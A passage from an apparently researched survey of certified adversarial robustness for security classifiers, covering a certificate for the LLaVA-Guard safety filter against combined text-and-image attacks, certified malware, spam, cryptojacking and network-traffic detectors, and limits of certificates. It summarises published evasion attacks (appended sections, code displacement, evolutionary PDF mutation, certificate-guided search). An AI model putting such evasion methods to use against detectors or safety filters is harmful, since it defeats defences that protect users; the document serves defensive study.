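Researchers tested a joint certificate for text and images on LLaVA-Guard, an existing safety filter, without retraining it. They collected 400 pairs, each with a text and an image that are harmless separately but harmful together, and tried to certify that the filter's "unsafe" verdict would survive an attack. On the 100 pairs that at least one of the compared methods could certify, the joint certificate covered an average of 3.07 appended tokens, compared with 3.26 for text-only smoothing. With one token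 appended, the average certified image radius was 3.76, compared with 3.99 for image-only smoothing. Against tokens inserted or replaced anywhere in the text, the certificate covered an average of only 0.33 tokens. Certification took about 500 seconds per pair on an H100 graphics processor.

These results depend on a very low threshold. The smoothed filter returns "unsafe" if a noisy copy has more than a 0.0046% chance, or about one in 22,000, of getting that label. An ordinary majority vote would certify far less. As with other smoothed classifiers, a deployed filter can only estimate this probability by sampling. If an attack lowered the probability to just above the threshold, a filter that sampled 10,000 copies would get no "unsafe" labels about 63% of the time. Delattre and colleagues attacked 20 pairs and never broke the certificate, but a filter that relies on sampling could still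 miss inputs that the certificate covers.

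## What has been certified for malware detectors?

An attacker who alters a photograph usually has to keep it looking like the original, but one who alters a malicious program can change any number of bytes as long as the program still works. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, argue that a limit on the size of the change is therefore a poor model of malware attacks, which are limited instead by which changes the attacker can make without breaking the program. An attacker can easily append data to a Windows program, add sections that the program never uses or overwrite header fields that Windows ignores. Removing an imported function is harder because it requires the source code, which someone who has bought the malware may not have.

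### Altering features and altering files

The detectors in this section are static, meaning that they examine a file without running it. Many take as input only a list of features extracted from the file, such as its size, its number of sections and the functions it imports. EMBER, a standard feature set for Windows programs, has 2,381 features. A feature-space attack changes the feature values directly, while a file-space attack changes the file. The distinction hardly matters for images, because the pixel values are the features, but it matters for malware, because there is generally no way to turn a list of features back into a program, and many lists match no working program.

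Chen, Wang and colleagues measured this gap in *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019). They fooled an ordinarily trained PDF classifier on every malicious test file by changing the files' input features. They then rebuilt 495 of the altered feature lists as real PDFs. The classifier caught 28% of the rebuilt files, and most of the others were no longer malicious. Only about six of the 495 evaded the classifier and still worked as malware.

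A certificate in feature space still protects files if the perturbation set includes every feature list that the permitted file edits can produce. Extra lists that match no working file don't weaken the guarantee, but they make it harder to prove.

### Certifying changes to a PDF's tree

A PDF consists of objects that refer to one another, and a parser can arrange them as a tree. The path /Root/OpenAction/JS, for example, leads to JavaScript that runs when someone opens the file. Chen and colleagues use 3,514 features, each of which is 1 if a particular path exists in the tree and 0 if not.

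The subtree distance between two PDFs is the number of subtrees directly under the root that differ. There are 42 possible subtrees, and the size of the change within each one doesn't matter. Inserting a thousand harmless pages is a change of distance one because all the pages go under /Root/Pages. That subtree has 1,195 features, so changing it alone can produce up to $2^{1195}$ feature lists. Changing the metadata subtree affects at most four features, but it also counts as distance one.

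Each property that Chen and colleagues certify states that a malicious PDF will stay classified as malicious under every change of a certain kind:

- For insertion at distance one, the attacker picks one subtree and adds any combination of paths to it.
- For deletion at distance one, the attacker picks one subtree and removes any part of it, or all of it.
- For deletion at distance two, the attacker does the same in two subtrees.
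- For insertion at distance 42, the attacker adds anything anywhere but removes nothing.

These properties can be written as boxes, with one interval per feature. If a subtree's features are (1, 0, 1, 0), insertion lets each 0 vary between 0 and 1 and fixes the 1s, while deletion lets each 1 vary between 0 and 1 and fixes the 0s. All other subtrees keep their original values. Certifying one file against insertion at distance one requires checking the network on 42 boxes, one per subtree, and every check must succeed.

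Chen and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 200 ReLUs, giving equal weight to the ordinary loss and the worst-case loss over the boxes. They bounded the worst case with symbolic intervals, a form of linear relaxation. Training on both distance-one properties took 84 minutes. In the table of their results, the false positive rate is the share of harmless PDFs classified as malicious, and certified accuracy is measured on the 3,416 malicious test files.

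| Training | Clean accuracy | False positives | Deletion, 1 subtree | Insertion, 1 subtree | Deletion, 2 subtrees | Insertion, all 42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.95% | 0.07% | 90.25% | 0% | 49.82% | 0% |
| Adversarial, distance one | 99.92% | 0.15% | 98.51% | 0% | 87.47% | 0% |
| Certified, distance one | 99.74% | 0.56% | 99.68% | 91.86% | 85.28% | 0% |
| Certified, distance one and all 42 | 99.15% | 1.89% | 99.03% | 99.00% | 58.58% | 88.99% |

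(The paper's conclusion describes 99.68% and 85.28% as the results for insertion and deletion, but both are for deletion.)

Certified training made the biggest difference for insertions. The adversarially trained network withstood a gradient attack at distance one on 84.6% of files, but the verifier could not prove any of them robust. A network that Chen and colleagues trained only against insertions anywhere has 99.21% certified accuracy for insertions in all 42 subtrees but 91.86% for insertions in one. Any file that is safe against the first is also safe against the second, so the one-subtree check must sometimes fail on robust files, and 91.86% may be too low.

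The small distance also limits false alarms. Chen and colleagues cite earlier adversarial training without a distance limit that raised the false positive rate to 85% for a PDF classifier and 67% for an Android one. Evasive malware imitates harmless files, so a network trained to catch every possible imitation starts to flag harmless files too.

### Attackers who ignore the limits

The certificates don't cover an attacker who inserts in one subtree while deleting from another, or who changes many subtrees at once. Chen and colleagues tested such changes with an evolutionary attack that repeatedly mutates real PDFs and runs them in a sandbox to check that they are still malicious. Every file eventually evaded the network certified at distance one, but this took up to 43 mutations per file, compared with two for the ordinary network, and up to 475 changed features, compared with 133.

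The network also trained against insertions everywhere in the document was harder to evade. An attack designed against it, which moves the malicious code around the document and spreads its edits over many subtrees, had evaded it on 56% of files after three weeks. That network also did best against an attacker who starts from a harmless PDF and adds malicious code, although it caught only 50.8% of these files. The ordinary network and the one certified at distance one caught none.

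### Features that an attacker can only raise

Gimenez and colleagues drop the distance limit. They choose features that the permitted edits can increase but never decrease, such as the number of sections. Their classifier is monotone, meaning that its malice score never falls when a feature rises. An attacker can then make any number of permitted edits without lowering the score, so a file classified as malicious stays that way.

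Many standard features don't qualify. EMBER, for example, records each byte value's share of all bytes, which an attacker can lower by adding other bytes. Gimenez and colleagues therefore picked 40 features by hand, assuming that the attacker has no source code. They ran eight attacks on 200 correctly detected malware samples. In the table, "resisted" is the share of samples on which every attack failed. AUC is the probability that the detector gives a random malicious file a higher score than a random harmless one, so guessing gives 50%.

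| Model | 40 chosen features: AUC | Resisted | EMBER: AUC | Resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monotone network | 69.0% | 100% | 87.4% | 71.5% |
| Ordinary network | 89.9% | 100% | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| Monotone boosted trees | 76.2% | 100% | 92.7% | 73.5% |
| Random forest | 94.6% | 98.5% | 96.2% | 81.0% |

Only the monotone models with the chosen features have a guarantee, and getting it greatly reduces their ability to detect malware. With the same features, the ordinary network resisted every attack tried and had an AUC 21 points higher, so most of the practical benefit came from choosing the features well. Monotone models didn't help with EMBER, whose feature values can decrease.

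The guarantee also holds only if the attacker cannot lower any feature. Chen and colleagues trained monotone classifiers for PDFs, from which attackers can often delete content easily. One classifier had 99.04% certified accuracy against insertions anywhere but only 7.67% against deletions in one subtree. An attack that combined deletions with moving the malicious code to another part of the document evaded this classifier on every file, using at most ten feature changes.

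Gimenez and colleagues prove that every robust detector can be rewritten as a monotone classifier on suitable features. The detector's own score would qualify as such a feature, so the theorem doesn't help with finding good ones. Their system, ERDALT, is meant to learn good features from examples of attacks. For example, an attacker who replaces calls to one Windows function with calls to an equivalent one changes both call counts but not their sum. ERDALT uses a linear layer to find such combinations and feeds them to a monotone network. With EMBER features, it reached an AUC of 93.0% and resisted the attacks on 96% of samples. It has no certificate against edits missing from its training examples.

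Gimenez and colleagues cite a 2017 Android malware detector by Demontis and colleagues that limits the Lipschitz constant of a linear classifier. The certificate for such a model is simple if the features are yes-or-no values. If no weight is larger than 0.1 in absolute value and a file's score is 1 above the threshold, changing any nine features lowers the score by at most 0.9, which cannot flip the decision.

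### Small changes to numerical features

Other work applies the norms used for images to malware features. Robinette, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Case Study*, verified small, ordinarily trained networks on BODMAS, a data set with 2,381 features per file. When every feature could vary by up to 0.1% of its range, the two verifiers certified 27 and 34 of 100 files for a network with 16 hidden neurons. Both verifiers certified all 100 when only the 39 continuous and count features could vary by that amount.

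Robinette and colleagues point out that many of these changes have no meaning for a real file. A program either has a debug section or doesn't, so nobody can change that feature by 0.1%. Their second test, on Malimg, has the same problem. There, networks identify malware families from images in which each pixel's brightness represents a byte. At a radius of 2/255, the verifiers certified 82% and 86% of 125 images for the largest network. But changing the values of a program's bytes by one or two would usually break it, while an attacker can append thousands of bytes without harming it.

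*Towards Certified Malware Detection* (Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues, April 2026) applies randomized smoothing to EMBER features. It divides the features into groups of about 50, sets a fifth of the groups to zero, adds Gaussian noise to a tenth of the remaining features and takes a vote over 50 such copies. It then computes a radius with the formula $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from Gaussian smoothing.

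That formula requires noise on every feature, and Giri and colleagues don't prove that it still holds when most features have none. In that case the formula can fail badly. Suppose the base classifier labels a file malicious whenever one feature is at least zero, and the file's value for that feature is 0.001. About 96% of the copies are then labeled malicious, and with σ = 0.3 the formula gives a radius of about 0.53. Yet lowering the feature by 0.002 flips the label of the 72% of copies in which that feature was neither zeroed nor noisy, which changes the vote.

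Their experiments don't show much benefit against real attacks either. They altered malware with PyMetaEngine, which rewrites a program's instructions without changing what it does. The unprotected detector still caught 99.80% of the altered files, and the smoothed one caught 99.86%. The gap was large only when they added artificial noise to the features. Giri and colleagues also list CertRob, a 2024 system that applies smoothing to PDF malware.

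### Deleting bytes at random

*RS-Del* applies random deletion to the file itself, and its certificate covers insertions, deletions and substitutions. Huang and colleagues tested it with MalConv, a convolutional network that reads a program's raw bytes, up to two megabytes in their set-up. The table shows results for Sleipnir2, a data set with about 7,000 malicious and 7,000 harmless test files.

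| Deletion rate | Clean accuracy | Median certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9% | – |
| 90% | 97.1% | 6 bytes |
| 97% | 97.4% | 22 bytes |
| 99% | 98.1% | 68 bytes |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 bytes |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 bytes |

At a deletion rate of 99.5%, certified accuracy is 91% at a radius of 128 bytes. Accuracy can stay high despite so much deletion because the vote combines many copies of each file, each containing different bytes, and because signs that a file is malicious may occur in several places. Huang and colleagues also suspect that the data set is easy. On VTFeed, a larger collection from the scanning service VirusTotal, clean accuracy fell from 98.9% to 92.1% at a 97% deletion rate and to 86.9% at 99%.

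The median radius of 137 bytes is close to the maximum of 138 for that deletion rate, but only about 0.06% of a file's length. One of two ways Huang and colleagues found to extend the guarantee is to delete whole machine instructions instead of single bytes. This gives a median radius of 137 instructions, each of which can be several bytes long, and a clean accuracy of 96.8%.

The other is to lower the share of votes needed to call a file malicious. With a threshold of 5%, an attacker has to get almost all the copies classified as harmless, and the median radius for malicious files rises to 578 bytes. For harmless files it falls to ten bytes, which matters less because attackers rarely want a harmless file blocked. Huang and colleagues made the base network less likely to flag each copy, which kept the false positive rate at 0.5%. The detector still missed about 7% of malware.

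For comparison, a set of hand-written detection rules, of a kind widely used in industry, was run on samples from VTFeed. In 83% of the matches, fewer than 128 bytes triggered the rule, so an attacker could defeat most of these rules with a change of that size. Certification is slow. At a 95% deletion rate, certifying the Sleipnir2 test set took 65 hours, while the ordinary network classified it in five minutes.

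### Voting over windows

An attacker can exceed a limit of 137 bytes by appending one long block of data. *DRSM* (Saha, Wang and colleagues, 2023) adapts an image defence against attackers who may repaint one patch. It splits a file into windows of consecutive bytes, classifies each window separately with MalConv and takes a majority vote. A block of altered bytes can affect only the windows it touches. There are few enough windows for the detector to classify them all, so the certificate is deterministic.

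Gibert, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing*, set out the guarantee for a similar detector. If each window has $z$ bytes, a patch of $p$ consecutive bytes touches at most

$$\Delta=\lceil p/z\rceil+1$$

windows. Each of these can switch from "malicious" to "benign", which reduces the lead by two votes. The verdict on a malicious file therefore holds if

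$$n_{\text{malicious}}\ge n_{\text{benign}}+2\Delta.$$

If a file of one million bytes is split into 100 windows and 80 of them are labeled "malicious", that label leads by 60 votes. Δ can therefore be as large as 30, and the certificate covers any single patch of up to 290,000 bytes.

Insertions are harder because they shift all later bytes into different windows. Gibert and colleagues solve this by padding the header and each section to a whole number of windows, which confines inserted content to its own windows. Inserted content can then add benign votes but not remove malicious ones, so a lead of Δ is enough. In the example, the attacker could insert or append 60 windows (600,000 bytes) without changing the verdict, because a tie counts as malicious.

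This guarantee covers far more bytes than RS-Del's, but only if they are close together. A two-byte patch can straddle a boundary, so it counts as two windows. Sixteen such patches, or 32 bytes, are enough to void the certificate in the example. Huang and colleagues object that many published attacks aren't confined to a patch. The vote also flags a file only if most of it looks malicious, so the detector may miss a small payload inside a large harmless program even before any attack.

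An older defence against added bytes removed negative weights from MalConv's last layer so that nothing in a file could count as evidence that the file is harmless. Saha and colleagues report a clean accuracy of 88.36% for that network.

### How many bytes do real attacks change?

Huang and colleagues ran five published attacks on 500 malicious files from Sleipnir2. The table gives the median edit distance between the original and altered files, and the share of files on which each attack succeeded. In the Disp and Slack attacks, the attacker had access to the network's internals. RS-Del used a 97% deletion rate in these tests, which limits its certificates to edit distances of at most 22 bytes.

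| Attack | Method | Median edit distance | Success against MalConv | Success against RS-Del |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HField | Changes header fields that don't affect the program | 17 bytes | 0.6% | 0% |
| HDOS | Changes an old header that modern Windows ignores | 58 bytes | 0% | 0% |
| Disp | Moves code and fills the gaps with instructions that do nothing | 17,200 bytes | 73.8% | 56.7% |
| Slack | Fills unused space with crafted noise | 34,700 bytes | 57.9% | 85.3% |
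| GAMMA | Appends sections from harmless programs | 2.1 million bytes | 99.2% | 54.1% |

A certificate of 137 bytes covers the median edit of both header attacks, but those attacks rarely worked against the ordinary network. The attacks that did work changed over a hundred times as many bytes. Smoothing sometimes reduced their success, without any guarantee, and sometimes increased it. On VTFeed the pattern for the two largest attacks was reversed, with Slack's success falling from 96.0% to 43.9% and GAMMA's rising from 76.2% to 100%.

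Window voting can cover longer insertions, but inserted content longer than the file can change the result even if all the file's original windows had the same label. GAMMA adds a median of 2.1 million bytes, which would be enough to defeat window voting on any smaller file. Disp moves code from several places, and each counts as a separate patch.

Raising RS-Del's deletion rate would not close the gap either. Certifying 17,200 edits, the median for Disp, would require a deletion rate of about 99.996% even if the vote were unanimous. Each copy of a two-megabyte program would then contain about 85 bytes.

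## What has been certified for spam, cryptomining and network-traffic classifiers?

A detector for Twitter spam accounts might use an account's age in days, its number of followers and the share of its tweets that contain links. A single radius makes little sense for these features, because they have different units and some are much cheaper to change than others. *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2021) studied 6,125 posts offering Twitter accounts for sale on an underground forum. Accounts with names of up to four characters cost $1,598 on average, and those with longer names cost $298. Prices also rose with the number of followers, whereas a spammer can rewrite a profile description for free.

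Chen and colleagues therefore replace the radius with properties that must hold for every possible input. These global properties still hold when attackers change their behaviour, whereas certificates for last year's test examples may not apply to this year's spam. No useful classifier can keep its label fixed around every input, so the properties either limit how much the score can change or protect only confident detections.

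### Five global properties

The classifiers compute a score for each input and label the input malicious if the score is at least 0. The sigmoid function converts the score into a probability that the input is malicious, so a score of 3.89 corresponds to 98%.

- Monotonicity: raising one feature while the others stay fixed never lowers the score. Cryptojacking websites, which secretly use visitors' computers to mine cryptocurrency, often run many background threads called web workers. Adding workers must therefore never make a site look safer. For other features the direction is reversed, so gaining followers must never make an account look more suspicious.
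- Stability: giving one feature any other value moves the score by at most a constant $c$. For the length of an account's profile description, $c$ is 8.
- High confidence: if the classifier is at least 98% sure that an input is malicious, changing a cheap feature cannot reverse the verdict. One cheap feature is whether a website uses a hash function from a known list, because an attacker can give the function another name.
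- Redundancy: the eight cheap features of a Twitter account form four pairs, such as the total and daily numbers of tweets. Changing both features of one pair cannot reverse a 98% detection, so an attacker must alter at least two pairs.
- Small neighbourhood: if no feature changes by more than ε of its standard deviations, the score moves by at most $c\varepsilon$. For Twitter accounts ε is 0.1 and $c$ is 50, so changing the account's age and every other feature by a tenth of a standard deviation moves the score by at most 5.

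The constants determine how much protection a property gives. With a stability constant of 8, a single cheap change might still reverse any detection made with a probability below 99.97%. For spam URLs, the small-neighbourhood property lets the score move by 15, so a detection is guaranteed to hold only if its probability exceeds 99.9999%. A classifier that gives every input the same score has all five properties, so they mean little without the detection rate.

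### Monotone classifiers

Monotonicity is the simplest of these properties to enforce. If every feature of a monotone classifier counts content, attacks that only add content are guaranteed to fail, as they did against the monotone malware detectors of Gimenez and colleagues. The attacker has to remove content instead, which may cost money or break the attack.

A linear classifier or ReLU network is monotone if all its weights are nonnegative. Boosted decision trees can be trained so that the branch for higher feature values never gives a lower score. Another type of neural network keeps the derivative of its output nonnegative while allowing some weights to be negative. Chen and colleagues compared these options. Each table cell gives the share of malicious inputs detected, followed by the false positive rate.

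| Classifier | Spam accounts | Spam URLs |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, unconstrained | 87.0% / 2.3% | 99.0% / 1.5% |
| Boosted trees, monotone | 86.7% / 2.7% | 99.4% / 1.7% |
| Neural network, unconstrained | 86.4% / 2.5% | 98.8% / 2.9% |
| Neural network, nonnegative derivative | 86.0% / 3.9% | 98.8% / 2.6% |
| Neural network, nonnegative weights | 78.3% / 2.5% | 98.0% / 6.9% |
| Linear, nonnegative weights | 70.1% / 2.4% | 93.2% / 18.6% |

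Monotone trees lose almost no performance, while nonnegative weights restrict a model far more than monotonicity requires. The malware detectors lost much more, but they had to be monotone in every feature. The classifiers here must be monotone in only 6 of 15 account features and 7 of 25 URL features, so an attacker can still exploit the others.

Monotonicity also gives little protection if an attacker can easily move a feature in the direction that lowers the score. For example, the spam score must not fall when the share of tweets with links rises, but a spammer can lower that share by posting harmless tweets. Stability, high confidence and redundancy limit the effect of such changes.

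### Repairing a classifier with a solver

To enforce all five properties, Chen and colleagues use a logic ensemble, which is a list of rules rather than a neural network. The model's score is the sum of the values of all rules whose conditions hold. For example, one rule might add −1.99 to the score if a website has at most one web worker and doesn't use WebAssembly, a format for fast code in browsers. A decision tree is a logic ensemble with one rule per leaf.

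Training starts with a single decision tree. A solver then looks for two inputs that together violate a property. Its yes-or-no variables record which conditions each input meets, and its linear constraints keep those conditions consistent and require the property to be violated. If the constraints have no solution, the property holds for every input. Otherwise, the solution gives a counterexample.

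Suppose the score may move by at most 1 when the share of tweets with links changes. In one example, the solver finds that for an account with 2,000 followers, changing this share from 0.9 to 0.223 moves the score by 1.31. The two versions of the account trigger different rules, with values $R_3$ and $R_1$, so the trainer adds the constraint

$$|R_3-R_1|\le1.$$

This also rules out the same violation for every other pair of inputs that triggers those two rules. The trainer replaces the sharp conditions with steep sigmoids, which have usable gradients, and trains for one pass through the data. It then moves the rule values to the nearest ones that satisfy all the constraints collected so far, restores the sharp conditions and runs the solver again. Training may also have shifted the thresholds in the rules, so new violations can appear. Once the solver finds none, the trainer adds another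 tree and repeats the process.

Training fails if the constraints conflict, but it succeeded for all 15 models that Chen and colleagues report. The median training time was 25 minutes for cryptojacking, 29 hours for spam accounts and three days for spam URLs, compared with one minute for ordinary boosted trees. The researchers also trained neural networks against attacks on the same properties. Further attacks found violations in most of these networks, and none was proven to satisfy the property it was trained for.

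### The loss in detection rate

The three data sets contain 4,000 websites, 40,000 Twitter accounts and 422,672 URLs. The table again gives the detection rate, then the false positive rate. A dash means Chen and colleagues did not train that combination.

| Property enforced | Cryptojacking | Spam accounts | Spam URLs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (boosted trees) | 100% / 0.3% | 87.0% / 2.3% | 99.0% / 1.5% |
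| Monotonicity | 100% / 0.3% | 83.2% / 3.2% | 96.3% / 3.5% |
| Stability | 100% / 0.3% | 86.0% / 2.1% | 92.9% / 3.3% |
| High confidence | 100% / 0.3% | 86.1% / 2.6% | 97.6% / 5.4% |
| Redundancy | – | 85.5% / 3.2% | – |
| Small neighbourhood | 100% / 0.3% | 83.9% / 2.5% | 97.1% / 2.8% |
| All that apply | 100% / 3.2% | 81.6% / 2.4% | – |

Enforcing all five properties on the account classifier lowers its detection rate by 5.4 percentage points. Chen and colleagues call the overall effect on performance modest, but some false positive rates are a problem. The cryptojacking classifier with all four applicable properties raises false alarms about ten times as often as ordinary trees. If one website in 1,000 mines cryptocurrency, it would raise about 32 false alarms for every real detection, compared with three for the ordinary trees. On spam URLs, the high confidence property more than triples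 the false positive rate.

A defender could instead ignore cheap features altogether, but this seems to hurt detection more. Trees without these features detected only 79.9% of spam URLs, and their AUC was 0.961, compared with 0.986 for the high confidence model.

That model was also stable, although it wasn't trained for stability. Training for high confidence prevents any single cheap change from lowering the score by more than 3.89, which is stricter than the stability limit of 8. Tightening the stability constant for spam accounts from 8 to 2 would also give high confidence against single changes, but it lowered detection from 86.0% to 83.3%.

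### Fitting noise to traffic features

Network-traffic classifiers detect attacks in flows, which are exchanges of packets between computers. Many use features such as packet counts, packet sizes and the delays between packets. In *BARS*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) certify such a classifier after someone else has trained it. They rightly object that global properties give no safe region around a particular flow. A property proved for every input does cover live traffic, though, contrary to their claim that global properties cannot certify it.

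BARS uses randomized smoothing with a separate noise scale $w_i$ for each feature. In its linear version, BARS-L, the noise is Gaussian. If the winning class has a vote share of at least $p_A$, the certificate covers every change δ with

$$\sqrt{\sum_i\Bigl(\frac{\delta_i}{w_i}\Bigr)^2}<\Phi^{-1}(p_A).$$

Suppose the scales are 0.5 for the packet count and 0.1 for the delay, both in normalized units. If the predicted class gets 90% of the votes, an attacker can change the count alone by up to 0.64 or the delay alone by up to 0.13 without changing the prediction.

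BARS learns the scales by gradient descent while the classifier's weights stay fixed. Training moves a noisy copy back towards the correct region if it gets the wrong label and pushes it outwards if it gets the right one, so the copies gather near the decision boundary. BARS then adjusts the overall noise level to maximize the average radius. BARS-G, a more general version, also changes the shape of the noise distribution.

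Wang and colleagues tested three existing systems. Kitsune learns what normal traffic looks like and flags deviations, CADE detects new types of traffic, and ACID sorts traffic into known classes. The table gives the mean certified radius for one class of traffic per system.

| System and traffic | β-CROWN | Same noise for all features | BARS-L | BARS-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitsune, harmless | 0.290 | 0.195 | 0.341 | 0.421 |
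| CADE, infiltration | 0.089 | 0.094 | 0.175 | 0.231 |
| ACID, botnet | – | 0.342 | 0.407 | 0.511 |

β-CROWN, a branch-and-bound verifier, has no result for ACID because it cannot handle that network's sine activations. On Kitsune, BARS-G took 20 seconds for 1,000 samples, while β-CROWN took almost three hours to test the same samples at 100 radii.

The mean radius averages, over all features, how far each feature can change on its own, so it can overstate the size of a region that is wide in some features and narrow in others. With two features, noise scales of 1.9 and 0.1 give the same average as two scales of 1, but the certified region has only 19% of the area. BARS also doesn't certify traffic that Kitsune flags as abnormal, so the Kitsune result shows that small changes won't make harmless traffic look suspicious, but not that attacks will stay detected.

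BARS-G has a more serious problem. Its theorem compares the vote on the original input with the vote on the altered input under different noise, which depends on the attacker's change. In deployment, that change is unknown, and the classifier uses the same noise for both inputs. Take a single feature and noise with the cumulative distribution $\tfrac12\bigl(1+x/\sqrt{1+x^2}\bigr)$. For a 90% vote share, the BARS-G formula gives a radius of 1.33. Suppose the classifier errs only when the feature lies between 1.21 and 4 above its original value. This gives a 90% vote share, yet a shift of 1.3 lowers it to about 49%, so the certificate is false. BARS-L avoids this error because its two noise distributions are identical. But both versions learn separate noise for each traffic class, so the guarantee also requires the noise to stay the same if an attack changes the apparent class.

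Retraining the classifier on the fitted noise is optional. For ACID, retraining reduced the success rate of a gradient attack on password-guessing traffic from 100% to 40%, and that of a stronger attack based on a generative network from 100% to 85%. These reductions were measured by running the attacks and are not certified.

### Padding, delays and dummy packets

BARS works on tables of features, not sequences of packets. Real attackers alter the packets, by making them longer, delaying them or inserting dummy ones. As with text, noise at fixed positions doesn't cover insertions. Random deletion, as in RS-Del, does cover them, but it counts any altered packet as a full edit, so adding one byte to each of 100 packets would count as 100 edits.

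*CertTA* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) certifies all these changes together. When it generates the random copies of a flow for the vote, it accounts for both continuous changes to packet lengths and delays and the discrete insertion of packets, so its guarantee covers combinations of the two. Delattre and colleagues, who derived the joint certificate for text and images, describe CertTA as an ad hoc method that combines several kinds of noise.

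CertTA trains its models before certifying them. Yan and colleagues applied it to six traffic classifiers, including transformers that read raw bytes, and tested them on two data sets against three attacks. They report much stronger guarantees than those from Gaussian smoothing, BARS and RS-Del, with very little loss of accuracy on unaltered traffic.

They also pair the certified classifier with an anomaly detector. Small changes to a flow are likely to fall within the certificate, while large ones make the flow look abnormal. The proof covers only the classifier, not the detector.

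### Noise only where the attacker has control

The classifiers in *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, 2026) are language models with eight billion parameters that read a flow's features as text. Li adds Gaussian noise only to features that an attacker sets directly, such as the destination port and the number of packets sent. The CIC-IDS-2018 data set has 14 such features and HIKARI-2021 has 25.

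Adding noise during fine-tuning made the biggest difference. Without it, certified accuracy on these data sets was between 14% and 57%. With two noisy copies of each training example, it rose to between 68% and 100%. On a third data set, RT-IoT2022, two copies gave at most 24%, but four raised the two models' results to 76% and 69%.

Certified accuracy on CIC-IDS-2018 depended less on which features received noise than on limiting the noise to a subset. Li's method scored 4 to 19 points higher than a model trained and certified with noise on every feature, but noise on a matched random set of features came within two points of Li's method on average. The choice of features still determines which changes the certificate covers.

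For 55% to 100% of the flows in the first two data sets, the certificate covers changing every controllable feature by up to 5% of its range. But it applies only if all other features stay fixed, and an attacker can influence some of those indirectly. For instance, sending extra packets may also change the flow's overall packet rate.

Li's certificates at σ = 0.25 also do not cover changes to yes-or-no features, such as TCP flags (control bits in a packet header), which an attacker can set at will. Switching one flag changes its feature from 0 to 1, a distance of 1. Li uses 200 noisy copies per flow, so even a unanimous vote certifies a radius of only 0.46.

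## What limits certified training in security practice?

The proof behind a certificate assumes that the attacker stays within the perturbation set and that the network runs exactly as described mathematically. Someone defending a mail server or a malware scanner can rely on neither assumption. Even when both hold, the defender has to deal with stable but wrong predictions, false alarms and the computation required.

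### Attackers outside the certified set

Attackers use whatever change works, whether or not it is small in some norm. Mangal and colleagues list published examples, including eyeglass frames that fool face recognition and stickers that make a vehicle's camera read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. These attacks completely change the pixels in a small area, so they lie far outside an ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255.

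Mangal and colleagues concede that the norm-bounded attacker is unrealistic, because real attackers can make larger changes but few can set every pixel separately, as the threat model allows. They defend norm-bounded robustness as a minimum requirement, because a classifier that fails under tiny, meaningless changes is not safe to use where security matters. They also see it as a basis for wider guarantees. For example, a rotation is not a small change in any norm, but researchers can describe it by its angle and certify a range of angles with similar methods.

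They also argue that nobody can formally define which images mean the same thing to a person. A second neural network could measure similarity, but an attacker might fool both it and the classifier. Proofs therefore need a simpler set of images, even if it leaves out many attacks.

The minimum-requirement argument works only if the attacker can make the changes the certificate covers. Anyone who submits a photograph can alter its pixels slightly. Similar changes to a program's bytes usually break it, so a malware detector gains little from resisting them. Limits on inserted or deleted bytes suit malware better, but successful attacks changed far more bytes than random deletion could certify.

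Cullen and colleagues point out that an attacker can also switch norms. An ℓ2 certificate covers ℓ1 changes of the same size, but only much smaller ℓ∞ changes. The defender has to cover every kind of change, because the attacker needs only one that works. Cullen and colleagues suggest combining certificates for several kinds of change, which would require more computation.

### A stable label can be wrong

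In *Position*, Cullen and colleagues describe a classifier that ignores its input and returns the same class 75% of the time. With two classes and a noise level σ of 0.5, the formula for Gaussian smoothing gives every input a certified radius of 0.34. These certificates are valid because the prediction is stable, but the classifier is useless.

This classifier would score badly on a labelled test set, since certified accuracy counts only correct predictions. A live input has no label and may have been altered before it arrived. An altered input can have its own certificate for the wrong prediction. Cullen and colleagues conclude that a certificate doesn't show whether an input has been attacked, and that only the absence of a certificate is reliable information.

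That conclusion is too strong if the size of the attack is limited. Mangal and colleagues prove that a live certificate is useful in that case. Suppose an attacker moves an input by at most ε, and the system certifies the altered input at radius ε. The original is inside the certified ball, so both inputs get the same label and the attack has failed. Cullen and colleagues accept this for an attacker known to be bounded. But an attacker who can move the input by 3ε may reach a point deep inside the wrong class, where the system issues a valid certificate.

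For certification on a test set, Mangal and colleagues prove a separate theorem that certified accuracy at radius ε is a lower limit on accuracy against every attacker confined to that radius. The theorem assumes that inputs with different true labels are at least 2ε apart, and that a change of size ε never alters the true label. It also applies to the whole distribution of inputs, while a test set is only a sample. With 10,000 independently drawn test inputs, a standard statistical bound (Hoeffding's inequality) shows with 95% confidence that the true certified accuracy is at most 1.2 percentage points below the measured one.

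A live system can abstain when certification fails, and either reject the input or pass it to a person. Attackers can exploit this by pushing an input certified at radius ε so close to the boundary that the system abstains, even when they cannot change its label. To prevent this, a Lipschitz network needs to certify the original input at 2ε. The input's margin is then at least $2\varepsilon K$, where $K$ is the Lipschitz constant, and an attack of size ε leaves at least $\varepsilon K$, which is enough for a certificate at ε. The relevant figure for such a system is therefore certified accuracy at 2ε, which is never higher than certified accuracy at ε.

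A classifier that abstains when it cannot certify a prediction would also abstain on many ordinary inputs. AD-CERT certifies 35.84% of CIFAR-10 images correctly at 8/255, so a system using it could abstain on as many as 64% of unaltered images. If a mail filter delivers messages when it abstains, attackers will try to make it abstain. If it blocks them, it will block a lot of legitimate mail.

Cullen and colleagues worry most about how people will interpret the word "guarantee". They think certificates may lead users to neglect other protections, which would make the certificates "security theater". They agree that even an incomplete improvement is an improvement, but still expect users to rely too heavily on certificates. They have no study of how users of certified models behave to support this prediction.

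### Using certificates to find attacks

A certificate also helps an attacker by marking out a region that isn't worth searching. Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2024) built an attack on this idea in *Et Tu Certifications*. The attack starts from the original image and moves in the direction that narrows the gap between the two leading classes. Each step is slightly longer than the certified radius at the current point, because a step within that radius could not change the label.

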